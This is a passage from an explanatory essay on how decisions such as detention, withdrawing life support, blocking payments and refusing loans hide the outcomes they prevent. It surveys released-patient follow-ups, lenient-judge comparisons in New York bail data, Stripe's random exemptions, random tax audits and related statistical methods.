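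A pessimistic forecast can also affect care when nobody formally withdraws life support. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors may treat a patient less intensively if they think treatment is hopeless. Six months after the arrest, 89% of the Korean patients and 74% of the Italian patients with two or more bad signs had died. Lagebrant and colleagues did not analyse the causes of death, so some of these patients may have died because doctors did less for them. The German doctors also knew the test results. These groups still provide much better evidence than records from hospitals that routinely withdraw support, but they don't rule out self-fulfilling predictions.

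### The clinicians' reply

Doctors can fairly answer that the guidelines already deal with much of the problem. European guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours and using several tests before making a neurological forecast, and the Korean and Italian results support this approach. When the signs are unclear, doctors are supposed to observe the patient and test again. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a trial in which a poor neurological forecast alone should not lead doctors to withdraw support before 72 hours. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025) describes another trial, in which an outside doctor makes the forecast but gives no advice about withdrawal.

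In practice, doctors are less careful. Among the patients Elmer and colleagues studied, a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons happened within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took 91 hours or more to wake up. However, the experts gave lower chances of recovery to patients who died within 72 hours, so doctors may have acted fastest in the clearest cases.

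Even later withdrawals often lacked the recommended evidence. In the trials that Lagebrant and colleagues used, 38% of patients with enough tests to judge had fewer than two bad signs when doctors withdrew support. Some of these patients may have had other serious illnesses or may have said they would not want further treatment. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), a German study, found that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an uncertain prognosis.

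Doctors also argue that patients would not always want to survive. *Postcardiac arrest syndrome* (2011) argues that staying alive in a persistent vegetative state may not be in a patient's interest, even if the only alternative is death. A hospital that never withdrew life support would avoid withdrawing it from patients who might have recovered, but it would also keep some people alive in conditions they would have refused.

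### Evidence and values

Such studies can estimate how often patients with particular signs wake up if treatment continues, how long that takes and how disabled they are afterwards. They can also show whether waiting another week makes a forecast more reliable. They can't determine how small a chance of recovery is worth pursuing, or which kinds of survival count as recovery.

Researchers differ on what counts as a good outcome. Elmer and colleagues include patients who leave hospital conscious but dependent on others, because many improve over the following months. Lagebrant and colleagues count severe disability as a poor outcome, but they measure it after six months, when patients have had more time to improve. Their finding that continued treatment helped no one with two or more bad signs therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as help. For every 100 such patients, continuing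 treatment led to 15 to 25 more survivors, all severely disabled. Some families might see that as a reason to stop treatment, while others might be grateful for the extra time or for any survival at all.

The 1% threshold involves a similar judgement. Elmer and colleagues chose it because medical professionals in an earlier survey considered it clinically important. They accept that relatives can reasonably choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for instance if the patient would not have wanted weeks of intensive care or a life of dependence. But relatives are not given that choice if they are told there is no chance of recovery when the real chance is one in ten.

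## Follow-up studies of people judged dangerous and then released

Unlike a death after life support is withdrawn, detention can be reversed. When a court orders a detained person's release, researchers can observe at least part of what would have happened without detention. American courts and prosecutors have set aside findings of dangerousness several times, for groups ranging from a few dozen people to nearly a thousand. Most of these findings came from psychiatrists and psychologists rather than a numerical score, but detention hid their mistakes in the same way.

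### Two rulings that emptied secure hospitals

New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in an institution for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state should have given him a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. New York then moved 967 patients in the same position from maximum-security hospitals to ordinary civil ones. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous, according to *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (Steadman, 2000).

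The civil hospitals expected trouble and, according to Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, set up secure wards and taught their staff judo. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza then followed the patients for four and a half years. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that 20% of the patients assaulted someone, counting attacks that caused no injury, and that only 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. Another follow-up covered 121 patients who had left hospital altogether. Over an average of two and a half years, courts convicted nine of them of a crime, and only one of those convictions was for violence.

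If we count any assault as a correct prediction, the psychiatrists were right about one patient in five. This rate doesn't quite measure how the patients would have behaved untreated, because they first went to another hospital, where staff could still restrain and medicate them. But hospital staff would also have noticed minor attacks that police never hear about. The results show that most of these patients did not need maximum security by 1966. The psychiatrists may still have been right when they signed the certificates, if the patients became less violent over the years.

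The Baxstrom evidence is strong mainly because New York transferred the patients as a group, without a judge or doctor first picking out the ones who seemed safest.

A similar ruling in Pennsylvania, *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), led to the release of 586 patients from a maximum-security hospital, where they had spent an average of 14 years. An early report on 438 patients found that within four years, 14% had injured someone or behaved in a way likely to injure someone. Thornberry and Jacoby (1979), in *The criminally insane*, concluded that the patients adjusted to life outside about as well as mental patients with no criminal history. They blamed the long detentions on "political prediction", in which clinicians regularly overestimate danger to protect the public, their hospital and their own careers.

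### Defendants rated dangerous and not dangerous

Steadman and Cocozza's next study included a comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had judged harmless, which neither ruling had provided. It followed 256 people charged with felonies in New York in 1971 and 1972 whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists assessed each defendant and rated about 60% of them dangerous. Both groups went to secure hospitals, and the researchers checked hospital and arrest records for three years.

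| What the records showed | Rated dangerous | Rated not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assault in the first hospital | 42% | 36% |
| Assault in a civil hospital after transfer | 8% | 0% |
| Return to hospital after a violent act | 3% | 2% |
| Assault in hospital after readmission | 29% | 19% |
| Arrest for any crime after release | 49% | 54% |
| Arrest for a violent crime after release | 14% (13 of 96) | 16% (11 of 70) |

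None of these differences was statistically significant. Steadman concluded that the predictions were "not accurate at all", which is a little too strong. The last row includes so few arrests that the group rated dangerous could have been anywhere from less than half as likely to almost twice as likely as the others to be arrested for violence. All four hospital measures slightly support the psychiatrists' predictions. The last row also leaves out more than 50 defendants rated dangerous whom the hospitals had not released, and the psychiatrists may have been right about them. But if the psychiatrists had been good at identifying violent people, the differences should have been larger.

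Steadman noted that the public still trusted such predictions. An Albany newspaper ran an editorial about four former patients, two of whom police had arrested over killings after their release. The newspaper questioned whether hospital officials who could not recognise dangerous people should have their jobs. When officials wrongly judged someone dangerous, detention hid the mistake, so, in Steadman's words, "the record of psychiatric overprediction is practically unblemished".

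### Studies in which the flagged group was riskier

The best-known evidence that psychiatrists could predict violence came from a centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, that mostly held convicted sex offenders. Kozol and colleagues reported in 1972 on almost 600 offenders, each of whom had been examined by at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker. The team recommended 386 of them for release, and 8% of these went on to commit a serious assault. Courts released another 49 against the team's advice, and 34.7% of these committed a serious assault. The team could evidently tell the two groups apart, but it was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the 49 it had called dangerous.

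Steadman objected that the two groups had not had equal time to reoffend. Eighty-two of the 386 had first spent an average of 43 months in treatment, which left them 5 to 11 months of freedom during the follow-up. Eighteen of the 49 had also received treatment, but they had 18 to 24 months of freedom. How long the other 335 people in the two groups had been free could not be determined from the published data.

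This is a serious flaw, but it may not account for the result. If all 335 were free for the whole follow-up of about 51 months, the people recommended for release averaged 42 months at risk and those released against advice averaged 40. Unequal time at risk would then explain none of the difference. It could explain all of it only if the second group had been free more than four times as long as the first.

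Results from the Patuxent Institution in Maryland are harder to interpret. Monahan reports that 46% of the patients whom courts released directly against staff advice committed a new offence, violent or not, within three years, compared with 7% of those the staff recommended for release. The recommended patients had also continued treatment on parole, so the gap reflects both the staff's ability to predict and any effect of treatment and supervision.

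More recent studies concern civil commitment laws, which let states detain "sexually violent predators", usually for no fixed term, after their prison sentences end. Washington passed the first such law in 1990. Officials refer people who seem to meet the legal definition, and a prosecutor decides whether to ask a court to commit them. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007) covers people who were referred but whom prosecutors did not ask a court to commit.

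Within six years, courts had convicted 31 of the 135 (23%) of a new sex felony. The rate was 2.7% within five years among 4,091 sex offenders whom the state released between 1994 and 1998. The extra year explains little of that gap. The comparison group included people coming from jail or community supervision, so the gap would probably be smaller if the comparison were with other serious offenders. Even so, the officials had clearly identified an unusually risky group.

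Perillo, Calkins and Jeglic (2021), in *Evaluating Selection for Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Commitment*, found a smaller difference. They studied 117 people who were recommended for commitment by expert evaluators but ultimately not committed. In this group, 11.5% were convicted of a new sex offence. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Sexually Violent Predator Commitment*, gives a rate of 5.0% for the general sample.

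An earlier report from New Jersey gives almost the same result. In *Sex Offender Management, Treatment, and Civil Commitment*, Mercado, Jeglic and colleagues (2011) found new sex convictions for 10.5% of 102 people who were nearly committed, compared with 5% overall, over an average of six and a half years. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the two studies share researchers and both compare their groups with 374 committed people, so they probably use many of the same records.

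### The study that California stopped

California's law originally limited each commitment to two years, after which the state had to prove its case again. Some people got out when it failed. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, and Kabe Russell, a social worker there, planned to use these releases to evaluate the hospital's treatment programme by comparing people who had completed treatment with people who had left without it. The hospital approved the study in 2004.

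*Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators* (Lave and Zimring, 2018) reconstructs what happened from memos, emails and testimony. Padilla identified 121 people who had left without much treatment and found clear records for 93. To avoid missing offences, he checked the state's criminal database and its register of sex offenders, then contacted prosecutors where the people had settled. He also subtracted time spent in custody from the follow-up period. After an average of 4.7 years in the community, six of the 93 (6.5%) had been arrested for a sex offence involving physical contact.

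Padilla had expected 37% or 38%. The group's average score on the Static-99, a standard checklist for predicting sexual reoffending, was six. According to the checklist's published figures at the time, someone with that score had a 36% chance of a new conviction within five years, or about 33 of the 93 people. Even if police had arrested all 28 people without clear records, the total would have been 34 out of 121, or 28%.

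In 2006, a lawyer trying to free a client obtained a court order for Padilla's testimony. After Padilla testified, the state halted the study, and a new manager, Jon de Morales, accused the two researchers of accessing criminal records illegally. An investigation cleared them in May 2007. In June, de Morales ended the study anyway and barred Padilla from using the data. Padilla later testified that the department had destroyed his boxes of documents. He and Russell spent well over a year applying to start again, while officials sent them from one agency to another. The hospital finally refused, saying it would not let "volunteers" do the work.

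The official reason was that the researchers needed separate approval to use criminal records. Lave and Zimring doubt this, since the investigation had just found no violation. They suspect officials wanted to protect the commitment programme but acknowledge that they can't know. Speaking to a journalist, De Morales called the idea of a political or economic motive "bogus", according to Reason's *After He Found California's Indefinite Detention of Sex Offenders Wasn't Working*. The state hospitals department told the magazine it had no records showing that the study was completed.

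Lave and Zimring eventually obtained data files from the state, but these were too damaged to repeat the analysis. Padilla died in 2013. The 6.5% therefore depends on his memo and sworn testimony. He had no obvious reason to want a low figure, which is some reassurance. A psychologist who often testified for the defence in such cases told Reason that Padilla had testified mainly, if not only, for prosecutors.

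### Why the rates differ

Researchers in other states have also followed people whom officials considered for commitment. Lave and Zimring cite a study from Minnesota, and Reason gives a figure from Florida. In *A Study of the Efficacy of the Sexually Violent Predator Act*, Montaldi (2015) explains that most of the Florida group had never been committed.

| State | People | What researchers counted | Share |
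|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 135 | Conviction for a new sex felony within six years | 23% |
| New Jersey | 102 | Conviction for a new sex offence, 6.5 years on average | 10.5% |
| Florida | 710 | Charge for a sexual offence with a victim, up to 14 years | 10% |
| Minnesota | 161 | Conviction for a new sex crime within four years | 6.5% |
| California | 93 | Arrest for a sex offence with contact, 4.7 years on average | 6.5% |

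Lave and Zimring attribute the gap between Washington and California to age. Padilla's group averaged about 50 years old, while Washington's averaged 38. In Washington, 39% of people under 30 were convicted of a new sex felony, compared with 18% of those in their thirties, 29% of those in their forties and none of the 16 people aged 50 or older.

Age probably explains part of the gap, but Lave and Zimring go too far when they call the two sets of results perfectly consistent. Sixteen people are too few to establish that the risk after 50 is close to zero. If half of Padilla's group were in their forties and half were older, Washington's rates would predict about 15%, more than twice what he found. Differences in how the states chose people for referral may explain some of the rest.

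Aging in detention also limits what a follow-up can show about the original flag. Palo Alto University quotes an estimate that sex offenders' risk of reoffending falls by 4% a year as they get older. At that rate, a 30% risk would fall to 17% over 14 years in detention, so a low reoffending rate after release would be compatible with a much higher risk at the time of the original decision. Perillo and colleagues prefer to study people who were nearly committed, because those people did not spend an extra decade or more in custody. But a court deciding whether to keep holding a 50-year-old needs to know that person's current risk.

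### Supervision, undetected crimes and weaker cases

Supervision can make a released group look safer than it would be unsupervised. Padilla wanted unsupervised people because, as he testified, "supervision is really a great deterrent". DiCiro, Sterling and Scott link court-ordered treatment in California to better outcomes among patients leaving forensic hospitals, although one of the three oversees the programme. *Role of Mandated Community Treatment for Justice-Involved Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* points out that few studies have examined whether the benefits last after supervision ends. A low rate under supervision may show that detention was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that those released would have been harmless without supervision.

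Undetected crimes are a larger problem for sex offences, since many victims never go to the police. Suppose the authorities catch only one in three of the people who reoffend during a follow-up. Washington's 23% would then become 69%, so most of the flags would have been right. The rate would rise to about 35% in Perillo and colleagues' nearly committed group and about 20% in California's. For a majority of the California group to have reoffended, the authorities would have had to miss at least 87% of the people who did.

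Nobody knows the detection rate for these groups. It may be higher than for other offenders because police already know who they are and where they live. If so, closer police attention would explain part of the difference between flagged and unflagged people.

Follow-up also ends early for some people because the state detains them again. In Washington, the state had civilly committed eight of the 135 by the end of the six years, after new referrals. Six others had received sentences of life without parole, all for new sex or violent felonies. Any crimes these 14 people would have committed later in the period are missing from the results.

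The prosecutors' choice of cases biases the results further. Mercado and colleagues found that New Jersey's attorney general was more likely to drop a case if the person had no earlier sex crimes, had not used a weapon and had older victims. The people released were therefore probably less dangerous than those committed. The researchers could not measure the difference because New Jersey had released so few committed people.

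Committed people would have to be much more dangerous than the nearly committed group to change the overall conclusion. Lave and Zimring cite federal data on released sex offenders, in which 8.3% of those with several earlier sex-crime arrests were arrested for another sex crime within three years, compared with 4.2% of those with no earlier sex-crime arrests. Perillo and colleagues found a rate of 11.5% in the nearly committed group, so if committed people were likewise twice as risky, their rate would be 23%.

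Padilla's group may have been more like the people who stayed in detention. At least two state evaluators had found that each person met the legal definition, and the group had the same average age and Static-99 score as people still committed. But the state had failed to win their recommitment, and in some cases a judge or jury may have seen real signs of lower risk. The Baxstrom transfers largely avoided this problem because the court's ruling did not depend on how dangerous each patient seemed.

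### Riskier than others, or likely to offend?

Defenders of these predictions tend to compare flagged people with others, while critics ask how many flagged people went on to offend. Both sides can be right. Monahan describes a scale that California's prison system tested on parolees. The small group it flagged was three times as likely as parolees in general to commit a violent act, but 86% of that group did not commit one.

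The researchers who followed the Baxstrom patients had the same difficulty. They found that patients under 50 with high scores on a scale based on criminal history were much more likely to become violent. Of 20 patients arrested for a violent crime after release, 17 fitted this description. But for every patient in this group who became violent, at least two did not. Predicting that none of the patients would be violent would still have produced the fewest mistakes.

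Better measurement has improved predictions without removing this problem. Steadman describes a later study of 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital. The researchers interviewed the patients every ten weeks and used official records and reports from other people, so they could detect violence that never led to an arrest. They sorted most of the patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. Within 20 weeks, about 45% of the high-risk patients had been violent, compared with 5% of the low-risk patients. More than half of the high-risk patients had therefore not been violent in that time. The difference between the groups may be smaller among new patients, because the researchers developed the groups using these same patients.

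A ninefold difference in risk is a good reason to offer someone more support or closer supervision. Whether it justifies detention depends partly on how likely the person is to do serious harm. One defender of psychiatrists' predictions replied to a critical colleague, "Who could do it any better?" Steadman answered that predictions used to detain people have to meet the standard set by law, so being better than other poor predictors is not enough.

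That standard is often vague. Washington's law applies to people who are "likely" to commit predatory acts of sexual violence if they are not confined. If "likely" means more likely than not, the recorded rates in all five states are well below the standard, although Washington's true rate could meet it if enough crimes went undetected. Jurors may use a much lower threshold. Reason reports that in a survey of people who had served on civil commitment juries in Texas, nearly 54% considered a 1% chance of reoffending "likely". A jury using that threshold could detain almost any released prisoner, since between 1% and 3% of offenders with no earlier sex convictions commit a sex crime within a few years.

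## Estimates from lenient judges and randomly exempted cases

The follow-up studies depended on courts that happened to release people, often many years after they had been judged dangerous. Two other designs recover missing outcomes more routinely. One compares judges who differ in how many people they release. The other, *random exemption*, leaves a randomly chosen share of flagged cases alone to see what happens. Engineers call these cases a holdout.

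### Lenient and strict judges

In many courts, defendants go before whichever judge is on duty. If the assignment is close to random, every judge gets a similar mix of people, so the defendants a strict judge jails resemble some of those a lenient judge releases. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this resemblance to compare an algorithm with human judges, in a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call *contraction*.

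Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases. Judge A releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return to court. Judge B releases 700, and 112 fail to return. Contraction is a four-step method for estimating whether an algorithm that also released 700 would do better than Judge B. It uses only cases from Judge A, the more lenient judge.

1. Set aside the 100 people Judge A detained, because nobody knows whether they would have returned.
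2. Rank the 900 people Judge A released by their risk scores.
3. Treat the 200 with the highest scores as if the algorithm had detained them. With Judge A's 100, that makes 300 detained and 700 released.
4. Count how many of the remaining 700 failed to return.

If 90 of the 200 high scorers failed to return, 90 failures remain among the 700. Judge B released the same number of people and had 112 failures, so the algorithm seems to choose better. This comparison can be made from recorded outcomes alone, without guessing what detained people would have done.

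With caseloads this small, though, the gap of 22 could be due to chance, since two equally good ways of choosing would often differ by about 13. Analysts therefore need a lenient judge with a very large caseload, or several lenient judges whose cases they can pool.

The method also credits the algorithm with Judge A's decisions. Judge A may have detained some of the 100 because of something in the courtroom that was not recorded in the files, and an algorithm working alone might have released them. The result therefore measures the algorithm's performance on cases that Judge A has already filtered.

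Contraction can only test policies that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge. It can't test a policy of releasing 950 people in 1,000, because Judge A released only 900. It also can't give the precision of all 300 detentions, because we don't know how many of the 100 people Judge A detained would have failed to return. We know 90 of the 200 extra detainees would have, so precision is 30% if none of Judge A's 100 would have and 63% if all of them would have.

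*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls earlier uses of several decision-makers largely heuristic and develops the idea more formally. It treats the assigned judge as an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. For this to work, judges must differ in how they treat similar defendants, and the assignment must be unrelated to anything missing from the files. Liu and colleagues, in their work on algorithmic frontiers, add that when judges have information missing from the records, the data generally support only a range of answers. To get a single answer, they assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

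### Bail in New York City

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They used records of 758,027 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants in the main sample, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Failure to appear was the main outcome because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The paper often uses "crime" as shorthand for it.

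The researchers trained an algorithm on some of the released defendants and tested it on others. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

The paper then simulates what would happen if the algorithm chose whom to detain. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in failures to appear. For every 1,000 defendants, this means about 84 failures to appear instead of 112, or about 153 people in jail instead of 264.

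These figures rest partly on guesses, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. The simulation assigns those people the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. To avoid such guesses, the researchers also used the lenient-judge comparison and found that stricter judges could have prevented more failures by detaining the highest scorers among the people lenient judges had released.

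A harder objection is that judges may have aims besides getting defendants to court. Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a 40% risk of missing court who is the only carer for two small children, and detains one with a 30% risk who is accused of a stabbing. These decisions look like a mistake if an algorithm ranks defendants only by their risk of missing court, but the judge may have known both risks and also cared about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues call the error of leaving out these other aims *omitted-payoff bias*.

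They replied by checking other outcomes. The algorithm's choices also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and the city could get these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. This answers the objection for judges whose other aims were safety or racial fairness, but not for the judge thinking about the children, because the data don't record who cares for whom. To prove that judges make mistakes, economists have to assume which characteristics a judge may properly care about, such as a defendant's age or the severity of the charge.

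The simulated gains also require judges to follow the algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) note in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that studies of algorithms used alongside human decision-makers have found mixed effects on accuracy and racial disparities.

### Imagining a judge who releases everyone

Arnold and colleagues used New York cases from the same five years to estimate the misconduct rate for a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned cases to this judge at random, the misconduct rate among the people released would match the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, but some New York judges release 85% or more of defendants, so the researchers measured how misconduct changes as judges become more lenient and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

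This table illustrates the idea with invented numbers. In the example, the first three rows represent real judges and the last represents the imagined one. *Misconduct* means missing court or being arrested again before trial.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Implied misconduct among those detained, if released |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 48% |
| 80% | 30% | 50% |
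| 90% | 32% | 52% |
| 100% (imagined) | 34% | Nobody detained |

The misconduct rate rises by two percentage points for every ten points of leniency, so the line reaches 34% at full release. The last column is calculated by subtraction. If all defendants in 1,000 cases were released, 340 would commit misconduct. Of the 900 released by one judge, 288 do so, which leaves 52 among the 100 detained.

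This gives a precision for the detentions, which contraction couldn't do, but it depends heavily on the last stretch of the line. If misconduct at full release were 36% instead of 34%, the precision for the most lenient judge would be 72%, and if it were 32%, the precision would be 32%. An error of two points at the end of the line changes the precision by twenty points because this judge detained only a tenth of the defendants.

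Arnold and colleagues need three assumptions:

- Courts assign judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The records support this, since the defendants' recorded characteristics don't differ systematically between judges.
- A judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. A judge who frightened defendants into behaving, or imposed unusually strict conditions, would break this assumption.
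- The curve the researchers fit is accurate near full release, where there are no judges to check it against.

They don't need to assume that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, which is useful because judges can disagree about whom to detain as well as how many.

The researchers used the estimates to correct a simple risk model trained only on released defendants. The correction cut the model's average squared error by about 12.5%, from 0.24 to roughly 0.21. A model that gave everyone a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the uncorrected model was poor. But the researchers had to use the same extrapolation to calculate the error for all defendants, including the detained ones, so the measured improvement is only as reliable as that extrapolation.

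The original model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Correcting for missing outcomes barely changed this gap, but a second adjustment removed it. In New York, Black defendants have longer criminal records than white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, so a model that counts past convictions gives them higher scores.

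None of these methods can help the hypothetical agency, because it releases nobody it flags. To learn anything about those people, it would have to release some of them.

### Letting flagged payments through

Stripe, an online payments company, does this with suspected fraud. It scores each payment from 0 to 100 and can block those above a threshold. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat, who then managed one of Stripe's product groups, explains how the company deals with the payments it never sees completed.

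In Manapat's example, Stripe processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 100,000 score above 50. The company lets a random 5% of those 100,000 go through and waits to see whether the cardholders dispute them.

| Score | Payments | Payments let through | Fraud observed | Estimated fraud if nothing were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

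Of the 5,000 exempted payments, 4,000 prove fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each exempted payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 payments above the threshold are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, a recall of about 89%.

Chance would rarely shift the estimated precision by more than about one percentage point in a sample this large. Stripe still doesn't know the outcomes of 95,000 flagged payments, but it can treat them as missing at random because it chose those payments by lottery. Guessing from payments below the threshold, where about 1% were fraudulent, would have given a very different estimate.

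In the example, the test lets through 4,000 frauds that the company could have stopped. It also shows that about 20,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments came from honest customers. A few of these customers might complain to a shop, but the company couldn't tell from complaints alone how many there were.

The label is also imperfect, because Stripe's model predicts whether a cardholder will dispute a payment as fraudulent, and a fraud that nobody notices counts as a legitimate purchase. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, so the company waits about 60 days before it treats a payment's outcome as known.

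### Spending less on the obvious cases

A payment with a score of 100 is probably fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. If a company lets through 5% of payments at both scores, it spends too much money confirming fraud it already suspects. Manapat recommends letting through a fairly large share just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A company might set a monthly budget for the fraud it is willing to allow, say $10,000, and spend most of it where the model's predictions are least certain.

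The weights then differ from payment to payment. A payment that had a one-in-five chance of going through counts as five. Manapat illustrates this with four payments whose outcomes the company saw.

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

With a threshold of 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of nine, of which five is fraud, so precision is 56%. The fraud in the whole table weighs six, so recall is five out of six, or 83%. If the threshold were 62, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 83%. Stripe can use real data in the same way to test a threshold it has never used, or any number of new models, without deploying each one.

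Four payments are too few to prove anything, and even a large sample can mislead if some of the weights are huge. A payment let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe first calculated its precision and recall over a moving window of 90 days, and the estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Letting through fewer of the highest-scoring payments saves money but makes the estimates less reliable, so the company has to decide how to balance the two.

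Fraudsters also complicate random exemptions by trying the same card repeatedly. If Stripe randomised each of ten attempts separately, it would count one person's behaviour as ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat solves this by exempting or blocking the whole checkout session. A detention agency would have a similar problem with members of one gang, who might offend together or not at all.

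### The model that got worse

Stripe started doing this for a practical reason. In Manapat's account, the company trained a model on nine months of payments, tested it on a later month with encouraging results, and began using it to block payments. A year later it trained another model on the same amount of data, with the same features and algorithm. The new model did much worse, first in testing and then in use.

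The first model had been blocking payments all year, and no one could observe whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. The second model therefore had to be trained on the payments the first had let through. People often guess that the decline came from fraudsters adapting, which they do, but Manapat didn't think this explained such a steep drop.

Suppose that in the first year 900 of 1,000 frauds come through services that hide the buyer's location. The first model learns this and blocks nearly all of them. The next year's data contain about 100 other frauds and hardly any from hidden locations, so the second model is unlikely to link hidden locations to fraud. If it replaces the first model, the 900 easily caught frauds can come back.

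With random exemption, some of those easy frauds stay in the training data. Stripe weights each one by the inverse of its chance of going through, so a payment with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20. The new model therefore learns from roughly the mix of payments it would have seen with no blocking. Manapat doesn't give before-and-after figures, so the talk is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how completely exemption solves it.

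### Random tax audits

Tax authorities have the opposite gap in their records. An audit reveals whether a return was accurate, so an authority learns only about the people it flags. It can measure precision directly, but it can't estimate recall without auditing people who don't look suspicious.

The US Internal Revenue Service has audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, separately from the audits it aims at likely evaders, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also uses only the random audits to train a score for choosing targeted ones, which avoids the problem Stripe had.

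Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the agency, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received their audit results a year later, and estimated the population's average misreporting. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times.

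| How the algorithm chose returns | Under-reported tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Lottery favouring high predicted amounts | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

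Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the error from 16.4% to 6.1%. Revenue was about 5% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The lottery in the third row gives every return some chance of an audit, with a much higher chance for suspicious ones, and weights the results as Stripe does. It almost eliminated the average error.

That average hides how much the estimates vary, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many runs. The lottery's estimates varied by about 31% from run to run, compared with 7.5% for the mixture with 10% chosen at random. In a single run, the mixture would usually come closer to the truth, even though its estimates are slightly biased. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery because many government programmes need estimates that are right on average.

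The real tax base is far larger than this simulated one, so auditing only the most suspicious returns might work worse in practice. Audits also miss some well-hidden income, especially among the rich. Critics have long complained that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and more than half of the random audits in the simulation found almost nothing.

### Accepting applicants in order to learn

A lender can explore by making some loans it expects to lose money on. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out how many such loans are worth making. In the model, each repaid loan earns a little, each default loses more, and a refusal earns nothing. The lender tries to maximize its total profit over time, counting later profits somewhat less than earlier ones.

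Suppose the lender needs 80% of borrowers in a group to repay in order to break even. If seven of the first ten repay, the lender should probably continue, because the true repayment rate could well be above 80%, and a profitable group would earn it money for years. If 700 of the first 1,000 repay, the true rate is almost certainly below 80%, and the lender should stop. In Wei's solution, the repayment rate the lender requires to continue therefore rises as it accepts more people.

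Under this policy, Wei's lender accepts everyone in a group until the evidence turns against the group, then refuses everyone, with no lottery for exceptions. Because refusals produce no new evidence, the lender can reject a good group forever after an unlucky start. It accepts that risk because its goal is profit. An auditor who wanted to know whether the refusals were right would need the lender to keep making a few loans to the group. Similarly, Einhorn and Hogarth's manager could hire a few rejected applicants by lottery each year and compare them with the chosen ones, provided both groups got the same training.

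Wei tested the policy on data from lending and criminal justice. A simulated bail policy can explore freely because its mistaken releases hurt nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that decision-makers who always use a strict threshold can learn poorly even when the population never changes. Some exploration is therefore useful beyond lending.

### Does the score change what happens?

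Random exemption shows what happens to flagged people when nobody acts. Researchers can also randomise the predictions themselves to test whether a prediction changes the outcome. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose running this test, which they call *intervention testing*, before anyone trains or deploys a model.

The tester randomly assigns each case a prediction of yes or no, lets people respond as they would to a real prediction, and records what happens. The two groups are alike except for their predictions, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions must be affecting the outcomes. Comparing people with high and low scores from a real model wouldn't show this, because a useful model's scores separate people who already differed.

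If a is the rate of the outcome after one prediction and b is the rate after the other, the paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The difference between a and b matters most, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

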